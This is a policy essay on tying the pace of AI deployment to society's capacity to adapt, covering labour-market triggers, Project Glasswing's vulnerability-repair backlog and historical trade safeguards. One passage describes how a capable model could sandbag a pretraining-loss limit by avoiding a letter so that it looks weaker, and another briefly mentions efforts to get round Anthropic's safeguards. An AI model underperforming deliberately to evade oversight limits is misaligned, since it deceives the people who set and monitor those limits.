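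Four months is close to a well-known doubling time, but that figure measures AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long software tasks would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 135 days, the horizon grows 6.5-fold in a year.

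The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. In January, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, had one of about 12 hours, which would mean a doubling time of two months. But the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could have been anything from three weeks to two and a half years.

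In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes METR's difficulty in testing models beyond 13 hours as a sign that AI is already outpacing our capacity to adapt.

The long-run trend in AI time horizons is more robust than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, although errors in timing the human experts could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that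 going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The time horizon is also a weak guide to actual workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on research tasks inside two AI companies, at a success rate of 80 per cent. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. An office will not lay off twice as many clerks when a model's time horizon doubles, so D for jobs is probably much longer than four months.

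An authority can compensate for the delay by acting early. If the effect will grow eightfold before the gate moves, the authority can set the trigger at an eighth of the level it would tolerate. But such a small effect is hard to detect. An authority willing to accept 400,000 displaced workers a year would have to act at 50,000 a year, or roughly 4,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

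A better answer is to pause further deployment until the figures arrive. The eightfold growth occurs only if deployment continues during the wait. If the state licenses 200,000 trucks and no more until it has surveyed the drivers, late data delay deployment but let no further harm build up. But finding out who has work after a year, and publishing the result, might take 15 months, so ten batches with nine waits between them would take more than 11 years. Most office software needs no permit, so the state has no existing approval to withhold on behalf of clerks, and for them the objection about delay still largely holds.

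Faster data would help in both cases. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht points out that AI companies can see from customers' requests whether people are using a model to help with their work or to replace whole jobs. He thinks the two uses could justify opposite policies, speeding up adoption that makes workers more productive and perhaps slowing adoption that displaces them. But each company keeps its own records in its own format, and an authority that relied on them would depend on AI companies for the evidence to restrict those companies' sales.

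### Gaming the measure

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, would fully apply to a figure used to decide whether a fleet owner could buy another thousand trucks.

American job training is a close precedent. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied agencies that were rewarded according to how many trainees had a job when they left the programme. The agencies had some choice over when a trainee officially left. They tended to report those with jobs promptly and keep the others on the books in case they found work later. This improved the agencies' figures, but Courty and Marschke found that it made the training less effective.

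Fleet owners could similarly rehire displaced drivers as yard staff for the month of the survey, or get rid of contractors, whom the survey might not count. The statistics office could make this harder by using tax records, which would show a year's earnings, and by auditing a random sample of firms.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pacing AI development with limits defined partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until a separate measurement showed that they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

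In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

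Deliberate cheating is possible too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that an extremely capable model could never use the letter Z. It would then predict ordinary text less well and look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

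Drivers' re-employment is easier to measure independently than loss, because a statistics office can count people without asking the fleet owners. The owners could still shift harm to people the office doesn't count, so the office would have to revise its definitions as the owners found ways around them. Goodhart's law therefore makes the measure harder to maintain, but the measure can still be useful.

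### Disagreement about harm

People can interpret even an honestly reported figure in opposite ways. Leicht notes in the same interview that an extra percentage point of unemployment might be a step towards a more productive economy with better jobs, but the people out of work may see it differently. He doubts that voters would tolerate two or three years of 8 or 9 per cent unemployment for a better economy afterwards.

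People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. A drivers' union and a haulage association that disagree about what counts as harm might both accept the 60 per cent trigger, the union because it protects wages and the association because a predictable schedule is better than a sudden ban.

Such a bargain is hardest to keep once it starts to hurt. In 1985 Congress set targets for the federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if it missed them. It relaxed the targets in 1987, and in 1990, when the law would have required very deep cuts, it replaced the system. Fleet owners facing a closed gate would lobby to have the rule relaxed or replaced too, and an automatic trigger can only force legislators to change the law in public, not prevent them from changing it.

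A national average can also hide severe harm to one group. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if all 2 million truck drivers lost their jobs overnight and kept looking for work, national unemployment would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. If unemployment had been 4 per cent, a rule triggered at 6 per cent would not take effect, even though every truck driver had lost their job.

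Separate triggers for each occupation would catch it, but they would also produce many more false alarms. If an authority watched 350 occupations, and each had a 2 per cent chance per quarter of crossing its trigger by luck, it should expect about seven false alarms a quarter. Waiting for two bad quarters in a row would reduce that to fewer than one a year, provided that luck in one quarter doesn't carry over into the next, but it would also delay help for the drivers by three months.

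### Anthropic's tiers and other automatic triggers

Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that forecasts of AI's effect on jobs diverge sharply, because they depend on the speed of AI progress, the pace of adoption and much else that nobody can predict. That uncertainty is a good reason to decide now what to do if certain things happen. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 does so in three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger":

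- At about 5 per cent, the government would prepare. It would give people investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, top up the wages of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs, and pay for training tied to particular employers.
- At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance and support workers in the hardest-hit industries.
- Above historical peaks, it would replace incomes for a large share of the workforce and look for new taxes to pay for it.

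If disruption reached the framework's second tier, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers, provided that these measures applied equally to every firm. This comes closer to a pacing rule for deployment than anything else a leading AI developer proposed in 2026.

Anthropic's proposal is still far from a rule that an official could apply. Anthropic doesn't specify the value at which the regulations would end or how long unemployment must stay high. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income, but sets no levels for them. "Historical peaks" could mean the 10.8 per cent of 1982, the 14.8 per cent of April 2020, or the roughly 25 per cent of 1933. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a temporary slump could make a lasting loss of jobs worse, and the unemployment rate doesn't show which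 is happening.

Ten per cent is also very high. Unemployment has reached that level only three times since the Second World War, in 1982, 2009 and 2020. For it to rise from 4 to 10 per cent, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work. If all 6.1 million highly exposed workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider least able to adapt lost their jobs, unemployment would rise only to about 7.6 per cent.

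Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers choose assumptions about AI and see the economy they imply. In its most extreme published scenario, output grows by more than 15 per cent a year by 2030, yet national unemployment reaches only 11.9 per cent, though it reaches 17.9 per cent among people who started in cognitive occupations. A trigger based on the national rate would therefore respond late even in this scenario. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the model omits policy responses and business cycles, so it can't show how well a gate would work.

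China has taken two similar steps, though neither amounts to a trigger. According to Lawfare, the country's AI Plus plan tells officials to assess the risks AI applications pose to employment, and in 2025 an official suggested possible limits on automating certain jobs.

Fully automatic triggers are more common in proposals to pay people. In 2019 the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending households money whenever the three-month average of unemployment rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. Her trigger would have fired in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work. The false alarm would have cost taxpayers money, but households would have received it. If the same signal had stopped a rollout of driverless trucks, it would have delayed safer vehicles for no reason. An authority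 should therefore accept more false alarms from a trigger that pays households than from one that stops a rollout.

A government could also avoid triggers and choose policies that work tolerably well however AI develops. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) consider such policies especially valuable because AI's economic effects are so uncertain. A faster unemployment insurance system would qualify, since it helps in any recession, though it would not slow the displacement of workers.

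### Would a trigger have fired in 2026?

HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. That unemployment rate is below even the level of Anthropic's first tier.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their title, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, indicates that they saw no contradiction between a calm labour market and a serious problem for one group.

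Studies elsewhere are mixed. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

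The triggers in this table are illustrations, apart from the 10 per cent, which is Anthropic's.

| Indicator | Reading in 2026 | Trigger | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 4.0% | 10% | Open |
| US employment gap for young people in exposed jobs | 19% | 15% | Closed |
| French hiring of young people | Fell more in exposed jobs | Any larger fall in exposed jobs | Closed |
| French total headcount | No discernible fall | Any discernible fall | Open |
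| Canadian youth hiring | Fell in jobs with little exposure too | A fall confined to exposed jobs | Open |

So France's gate would have been open or closed depending on whether its officials counted new contracts or all employees. The threshold matters too. In August 2025 the Stanford group's first paper on the subject had put a similar gap at 13 per cent. A trigger at 10 per cent would have fired by then, one at 15 per cent during the following year, and one at 20 per cent not at all.

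If the two Stanford figures are comparable, the gap grew by nearly half in a year, a rate that would double it in about 22 months. A year's delay would then have let the gap grow about 1.5-fold, far less than the eightfold growth in the earlier calculation. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and the growth could speed up, but on this evidence the delay objection is much weaker for jobs than for the abilities of AI models.

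The gap alone doesn't establish its cause. Brookings notes that researchers have no consensus on what AI has done to jobs so far, partly because many other forces affect the economy. Comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones, as the Canadian study did, controls for some of these forces, but not for those that mainly affect the exposed industries, such as a slump after overhiring in 2021.

The Stanford gap is still the most useful of these indicators for early warning, because it concerns the people AI seems most likely to affect first. It would have justified a trigger for cheap, reversible measures in 2026, such as help for young job-seekers and mandatory reporting by AI companies. But its cause seems too uncertain for the gap alone to justify stopping a rollout.

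### The comparison with central banks

Defenders of a pacing rule can reply that central banks already steer by something nobody can observe. Potential output is what an economy could produce without pushing up inflation, and the output gap is the percentage by which actual output exceeds or falls short of it. A well-known formula by the American economist John Taylor uses the gap to suggest an interest rate:

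interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

If inflation is 3 per cent and output is estimated to be 2 per cent below potential, the formula gives 4.5 per cent. If output is actually 1 per cent above potential, the right answer is 6 per cent.

Such errors happen in practice. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, reconstructed the figures officials had in the years around 1990 and applied Taylor's formula to them. The resulting interest rates differed considerably from those based on later, revised figures. In other work he argued that a similar error contributed to the inflation of the 1970s, which went on to pass 14 per cent in 1980. Productivity growth had slowed unnoticed, so officials overestimated potential output and kept interest rates too low.

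The comparison with central banks therefore helps the defenders less than they might hope. Estimates of potential output went wrong when the economy was changing in ways that past data didn't show, and a pacing authority would be estimating society's capacity to adapt during that kind of change.

Central banks also have advantages that a pacing authority would lack. They get inflation figures every month, while it takes a year to learn whether displaced drivers have found work. They can reverse a mistake about interest rates at their next meeting, but reopening or closing a gate won't return to work a driver who has retired early. They also aren't required to follow Taylor's formula, so their record supports informed judgement more than automatic triggers.

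In *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (2002), Orphanides and John Williams recommended that central banks respond more to changes in unemployment and less to its distance from an ideal level that nobody knows. Similarly, a state that licenses trucks could compare each batch of displaced drivers with the one before, and license fewer trucks when fewer drivers found work. It would not have to estimate how many drivers the economy could absorb. But a rule that responded only to changes would not slow a rollout that went badly from the start and never got worse, so legislators would still have to choose a minimum, such as the 60 per cent.

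## A test in cybersecurity: holding back AI models while defenders prepare

Adaptation can be measured faster in cybersecurity than in employment, because a software company can count the security flaws it repaired last week, while a statistics office needs about a year to learn whether displaced drivers have found other work. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model that was unusually good at finding such flaws so that defenders could use it first. No other AI release has come closer to being timed to a measurable capacity to adapt.

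### Adaptation and the time it needs

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from AI without changing which models exist or who has them. A hospital with backup power, for example, is better adapted to cyberattacks than one without it, whichever model the attackers use. To adapt, a society has to keep repeating three steps:

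1. Identify the risks and estimate how serious they are.
2. Look for possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience, which is much the same as adaptive capacity. They want adaptation to complement restrictions on models, because restrictions become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 required. Restrictions also block harmless uses, and people find ways round safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend releasing the most advanced models in stages, to give society more time to adapt.

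In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner called this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming, or at the latest when the capability first appears, and ends when the capability is widely available. Suppose power companies need 18 months to overhaul their security. If a model that could help attackers appears without warning in January, and anyone can download an equivalent the following January, the buffer is six months too short. Either forecasting the model six months ahead or delaying the downloadable version by six months would close the gap.

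Toner supports both, but opposes trying to stop a capability from spreading indefinitely. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later, so governments would have to watch more and more people with less and less success. She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Infrastructure companies could take too long to change their practices, or a new technique could suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking.

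### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected these capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

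Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to organisations that support the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Defenders could use the model to write repairs as well as find flaws, but very little of the support went directly to the people who would have to check and install those repairs.

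The company wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. In Toner's terms, it expected the buffer to be too short. It made a wider release depend on safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but did not require defenders to repair a certain number of flaws first.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a progress report published that day, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the slowest part of the work used to be finding flaws but was now checking, reporting and repairing them. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6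 to 12 months. It also said that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, an upgrade of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received that day. In Fable 5, however, a less capable model answers requests that could help with hacking. Anthropic now judged the safeguards robust enough for a public release. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders had found no general way round them, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

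The safeguards may well have been good enough, but none of the three earlier announcements had specified what standard the safeguards had to meet. On 2 June, an outsider therefore could not have known whether Anthropic was a week or a year from meeting its own condition.

That summer, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so defenders lost access along with the public. By September, Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models with fewer safeguards.

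### How long the buffer lasted

If Fable's safeguards work, its release did not end the buffer, because the public can't use it for hacking. The buffer ends when attackers can get an equally capable model without effective safeguards.

Nobody has established whether that has happened, or when. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident disclosed in July, which suggests that at least one rival was not far behind. For downloadable models, the best evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest of these models on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

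If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would appear between early October and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that one would appear between December 2026 and June 2027. By these estimates, defenders would have 6 to 14 months from April to prepare. Both estimates are rough, since a gap in test scores may not match the gap in what attackers can do.

### Flaws found, reported and repaired

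Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures for reports and repairs in May. The November figures come from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers are the people responsible for a piece of software, and a patch is a repair they release.

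| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share patched doubled while the number waiting tripled. An authority would have concluded that maintainers were catching up if it had measured the share, but falling behind if it had measured the backlog.

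The backlog is the better measure of whether there was enough repair capacity. Over those five and a half months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 flaws, even if nobody reported another. The buffer was probably 6 to 14 months long.

Four years is too pessimistic in some ways. Some flaws are more dangerous than others, and maintainers can repair the worst first. Many of the reports were also recent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 2,096 flaws that, in early September, Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, less than half the number in November. Some of the reports are also wrong, because no outside firm had checked the 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company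 stopped counting many duplicates in November, so comparisons with earlier months are not exact.

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, and his November analysis is much harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries:

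- Anthropic had reported 4,866 flaws to maintainers but not marked them as fixed.
- It had marked 217 as fixed.
- It had not yet reported 193.
- It had identified 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the ledger's 217 repaired flaws with the dashboard's 629. The ledger figure covers only entries with the status "fixed", while the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The number of reports is almost the same in both, so the share repaired is 4 per cent by the ledger's count and 12 per cent by the dashboard's. The dashboard's figure seems the better measure of repairs, because a flaw can be repaired without its status in the ledger changing.

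Cornelißen points out that neither figure includes the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Companies seem to have coped much better than volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, a speed Anthropic attributed largely to their repairing their own code. In October, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume, though it is unclear how much Glasswing contributed.

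A single figure for "repair capacity" would therefore hide the main problem, much as a national unemployment rate can hide high unemployment among truck drivers. A company with thousands of engineers can move some of them to security, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't easily put in more hours.

Checking reports also takes time that maintainers could have spent on repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault, 19 of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic's dashboard shows a much higher accuracy rate, 94.2 per cent, but only for the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Since late October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues,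 because so many were coming in.

### How many flaws attackers used

Vulnerabilities of every kind multiplied in 2026. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 new records in CVE, the main public catalogue. Clubic's article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* put the total at more than 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

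Even if attackers keep exploiting 1.4 per cent of flaws, the danger can grow as the number of flaws rises. At that rate, they would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000, but 1,400 out of 100,000. The steady share still suggests that AI had not made the average flaw more likely to be exploited, a milder outcome than many people feared in April.

Attackers had exploited an even smaller share of the flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck knew of 2 out of 442, or 0.45 per cent, compared with about six expected at the general rate. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be true, but early private reporting is supposed to let maintainers repair flaws before attackers learn of them, so we would also expect a low number if Glasswing was working. Nobody can tell from these 442 flaws alone what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone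 in April.

A large repair backlog and a low exploitation rate can both be accurate because they measure different things. The backlog shows that maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. The harm depends on how many of those flaws attackers discover and find worth using, and on how well other defences limit the damage.

However, the exploitation rate is a poor early warning. Attackers may use a flaw long after its publication, and victims don't always notice. The rate also counts a flaw that lets someone deface one website the same as a flaw that shuts down a hospital. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, which people called "Black October", as the moment when the risks of AI models began to materialise. He cited a report that emergency response teams were under strain, but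 thought this looked like the system working, because more people and money were going into repairs. The strain on those teams would probably have been a more useful signal for a pacing rule than the exploitation rate, because it shows up while there is still time to act.

### Whether the figures affected the release

Anthropic measured how fast defenders were repairing flaws, but nothing in its announcements suggests that it used the results to decide when to release Fable 5. By 22 May, 18 days before the release, maintainers had patched only 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. A rule requiring half of those flaws to be patched first would have blocked the release.

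Whether it should have is less clear. If the safeguards held, the public version gave attackers little they did not already have. Waiting would have kept programmers and researchers from using a better model for other work, and it would not have stopped anyone else from releasing an equivalent. The figures from maintainers would have mattered much more to a decision to release Mythos itself without safeguards or publish its weights, neither of which Anthropic did.

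The backlog would also make an awkward trigger because it grows when defenders search harder, even though the flaws were already in the software and are usually less dangerous once a maintainer knows about them. A rule that tied release to the backlog would let a developer release its model sooner by looking for fewer flaws or not reporting the ones it found. The typical time from a report to a released patch would be harder to manipulate this way, as long as an authority counted reports still awaiting a patch. In May, Anthropic gave an average of two weeks for serious flaws, but if that average covered only finished repairs, it left out the slowest ones.

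Defenders used the extra time unevenly. The partners found thousands of flaws, and the larger companies repaired many of them, including some that attackers might otherwise have found first with a similar model. In terms of the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe, identifying risks became much faster, but carrying out repairs did not keep up, at least among volunteers. Access was also narrow. Glasswing included about 200 organisations after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

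Anthropic did pace its own reports to maintainers' capacity. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and Anthropic says it now considers how many reports a maintainer already has when deciding whom to contact. It sends unreviewed findings in bulk to maintainers who ask for them. This informal arrangement is closer to a pacing rule than the model's release was, because maintainers can say how much they can handle and the company can respond within days. But the limit applies only to Anthropic, so a maintainer who has asked it to wait may still receive hundreds of reports from other people using other models.

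## Earlier laws that tied the speed of change to the capacity to adjust

Anthropic could release Fable 5 as soon as it judged its own safeguards good enough, but governments that want to slow a change usually need a law. Since the 1940s, several laws have made the speed of a change depend, at least on paper, on whether people could adjust to it. They covered imports, a hormone for dairy cows, genetically modified organisms and the admission of new countries to the European Union. Most have been in force long enough to show whether the delay ended and whether anybody used it to adjust.

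### Trade safeguards

When a country opens its market to foreign goods, some of its factories may lose customers faster than they can reorganise. A safeguard is a temporary tariff or quota meant to give them time to adjust. The United States wanted its trade agreements to allow safeguards, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 did. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards* contains the current rules, which date from 1995 and bind all members.

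Before limiting imports, a government must hold a public investigation and find that they have caused or threaten "serious injury", meaning a significant overall impairment in the position of a domestic industry. The investigators have to consider every relevant factor that they can quantify, in particular:

- how fast and how much imports of the product have grown, in absolute and relative terms
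- the share of the domestic market that the extra imports have taken
- changes in sales, production, productivity, use of capacity, profits and losses, and employment

Governments are not allowed to blame imports for damage that something else caused, such as a recession. But the agreement sets no thresholds for these indicators, so it doesn't specify how many jobs an industry must lose before the injury is serious.

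It is much more exact about time. A safeguard may last four years at first and eight in total, or ten if a developing country imposes it. A government that expects a safeguard to last more than a year must relax the limits at regular intervals. To extend it beyond four years, the government must show that it is still necessary and provide "evidence that the industry is adjusting". After a safeguard ends, the government must wait as long as the safeguard lasted, and at least two years, before imposing another on the same product, except for very short measures.

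In the United States, the International Trade Commission investigates, and if it finds injury, the president may grant protection but does not have to. According to *Safeguards*, Reynolds's history of the American law, the commission found injury in 33 cases between 1975 and 2001, and presidents granted protection in 19. All 19 measures ended, all but one within about five years.

Foreign governments can challenge a safeguard at the WTO, and by early 2017 its judges had not fully upheld any global safeguard they had reviewed. The United States lost four cases partly because it had measured the injury from all imports and then exempted countries such as Canada and Mexico from the limits. A pacing rule could fail in the same way if it counted every displaced driver but restricted only some driverless trucks.

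Industries also had an easier route to protection through antidumping law. A company complaining that foreigners are selling at unfairly low prices has to show only "material" injury, a lower standard than "serious" injury. WTO members imposed 155 safeguards between 1995 and 2015, but more than 3,000 antidumping measures. Antidumping measures have no fixed end, and a government can keep them after a five-year review if injury is likely to return. This rewards firms for failing to adjust, because an industry that has recovered, or shrunk to its competitive core, is more likely to lose its protection at the review (Bown and McCulloch, *Trade adjustment in the WTO system*, 2007).

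### Whether protected industries adjusted

The WTO agreement never defines "adjusting". Bown and McCulloch note that it could mean making an industry competitive again or helping its firms and workers to leave. They want governments to choose one of these aims when they impose a safeguard. The choice matters because an industry often becomes competitive by replacing people with machines or moving elsewhere. For example, many protected American textile firms adjusted in the 1950s and 1960s by moving from New England to the Southeast, which did little for the workers they left behind.

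Most studies have looked at whether protection made industries competitive, and their findings are discouraging. In *Has Trade Protection Revitalized Domestic Industries?*, a 1986 report for the Congressional Budget Office, Daniel Kaplan examined textiles and clothing, steel, footwear and cars, and found that protection had revitalised none of them. He explains that protection adds little to a firm's reasons to invest. For example, a new machine that would cut a shoe factory's costs by 10 per cent would do so with or without a quota on foreign shoes. The quota raises the owner's profits whether or not he buys the machine, so the extra profits help only if he wanted to invest and could not borrow the money.

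Footwear makers may have been in that position. From 1977 to 1981 the United States limited shoe imports from Taiwan and South Korea, and Kaplan thinks that American firms probably invested more as a result. But imports from other countries grew by 50 per cent in 1978, and Korean manufacturers put less leather in their athletic shoes so that the quotas no longer covered them. The industry's labour productivity rose by only 1 per cent between 1975 and 1979. The commission unanimously recommended extending the limits on Taiwan for two years because the investments needed time to take effect, but the president let the limits lapse. By 2013 imports made up 98.5 per cent of the American market.

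The best-known success is Harley-Davidson. In 1983 President Reagan put a 45 per cent tariff on heavy motorcycles, to fall in steps to 10 per cent over five years. Harley-Davidson redesigned nearly every component, restructured its debt and asked for the tariff to end early, which it did in October 1987. Reynolds calls this a success story. The tariff probably helped, but the recovery was already under way. The company had begun redesigning its engines in 1980, and *Did US safeguards resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?* (Kitano and Ohashi, 2009) estimates that the tariff accounted for only a fraction of its increase in sales. Few buyers regarded a large Japanese motorcycle as a substitute for a Harley, so higher prices for Japanese motorcycles did not lead many buyers to switch.

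The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, reports that studies found that protection had apparently revived only one industry, bicycles. The Economic Policy Institute, which is close to the trade unions, argues that protecting American steel in the 1980s was justified because a deep recession and an overvalued dollar were permanently destroying capacity. That is a reasonable case for delay when the pressure is temporary. It would not apply to driverless trucks, because once they are cheaper than drivers, they are likely to stay cheaper.

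These studies also provide little evidence about the kind of adjustment that matters most for pacing AI. Phasing in driverless trucks would be meant to help drivers leave the occupation, and nobody expects the drivers to become cheaper than the machines. Kaplan accepts that slower contraction can help when one industry employs much of a town, because fewer people then look for work at once. It also gives some workers time to retire or leave voluntarily. A factory that must shrink immediately from 1,000 workers to 700 has to lay off 300 people. If it has five years to shrink, and 4 per cent of its workers leave each year without being replaced, about 185 will have gone by the end and it has to lay off only 115. This benefit requires no investment or retraining, but the factory must stop hiring, and protection encourages it to go on hiring as before.

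Congress tried once to control how an industry used the time that protection from imports gave it. In 1984, as a condition of protection, it required the big steel companies to reinvest their cash flow from steel in the industry and to spend at least 1 per cent of it on retraining workers. The industry nevertheless sought more protection in 2000 and 2002.

### Steel limits that outlived their deadline

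The EU recently extended its safeguards on steel to the eight-year limit. It introduced them in July 2018, charging a 25 per cent duty on imports above a quota, and extended them in 2021 and 2024. Each time it extended them, the European Commission found that the industry was adjusting. For the second extension, the Commission collected much of its evidence through questionnaires to the steel companies, which stood to gain from a finding that they were adjusting.

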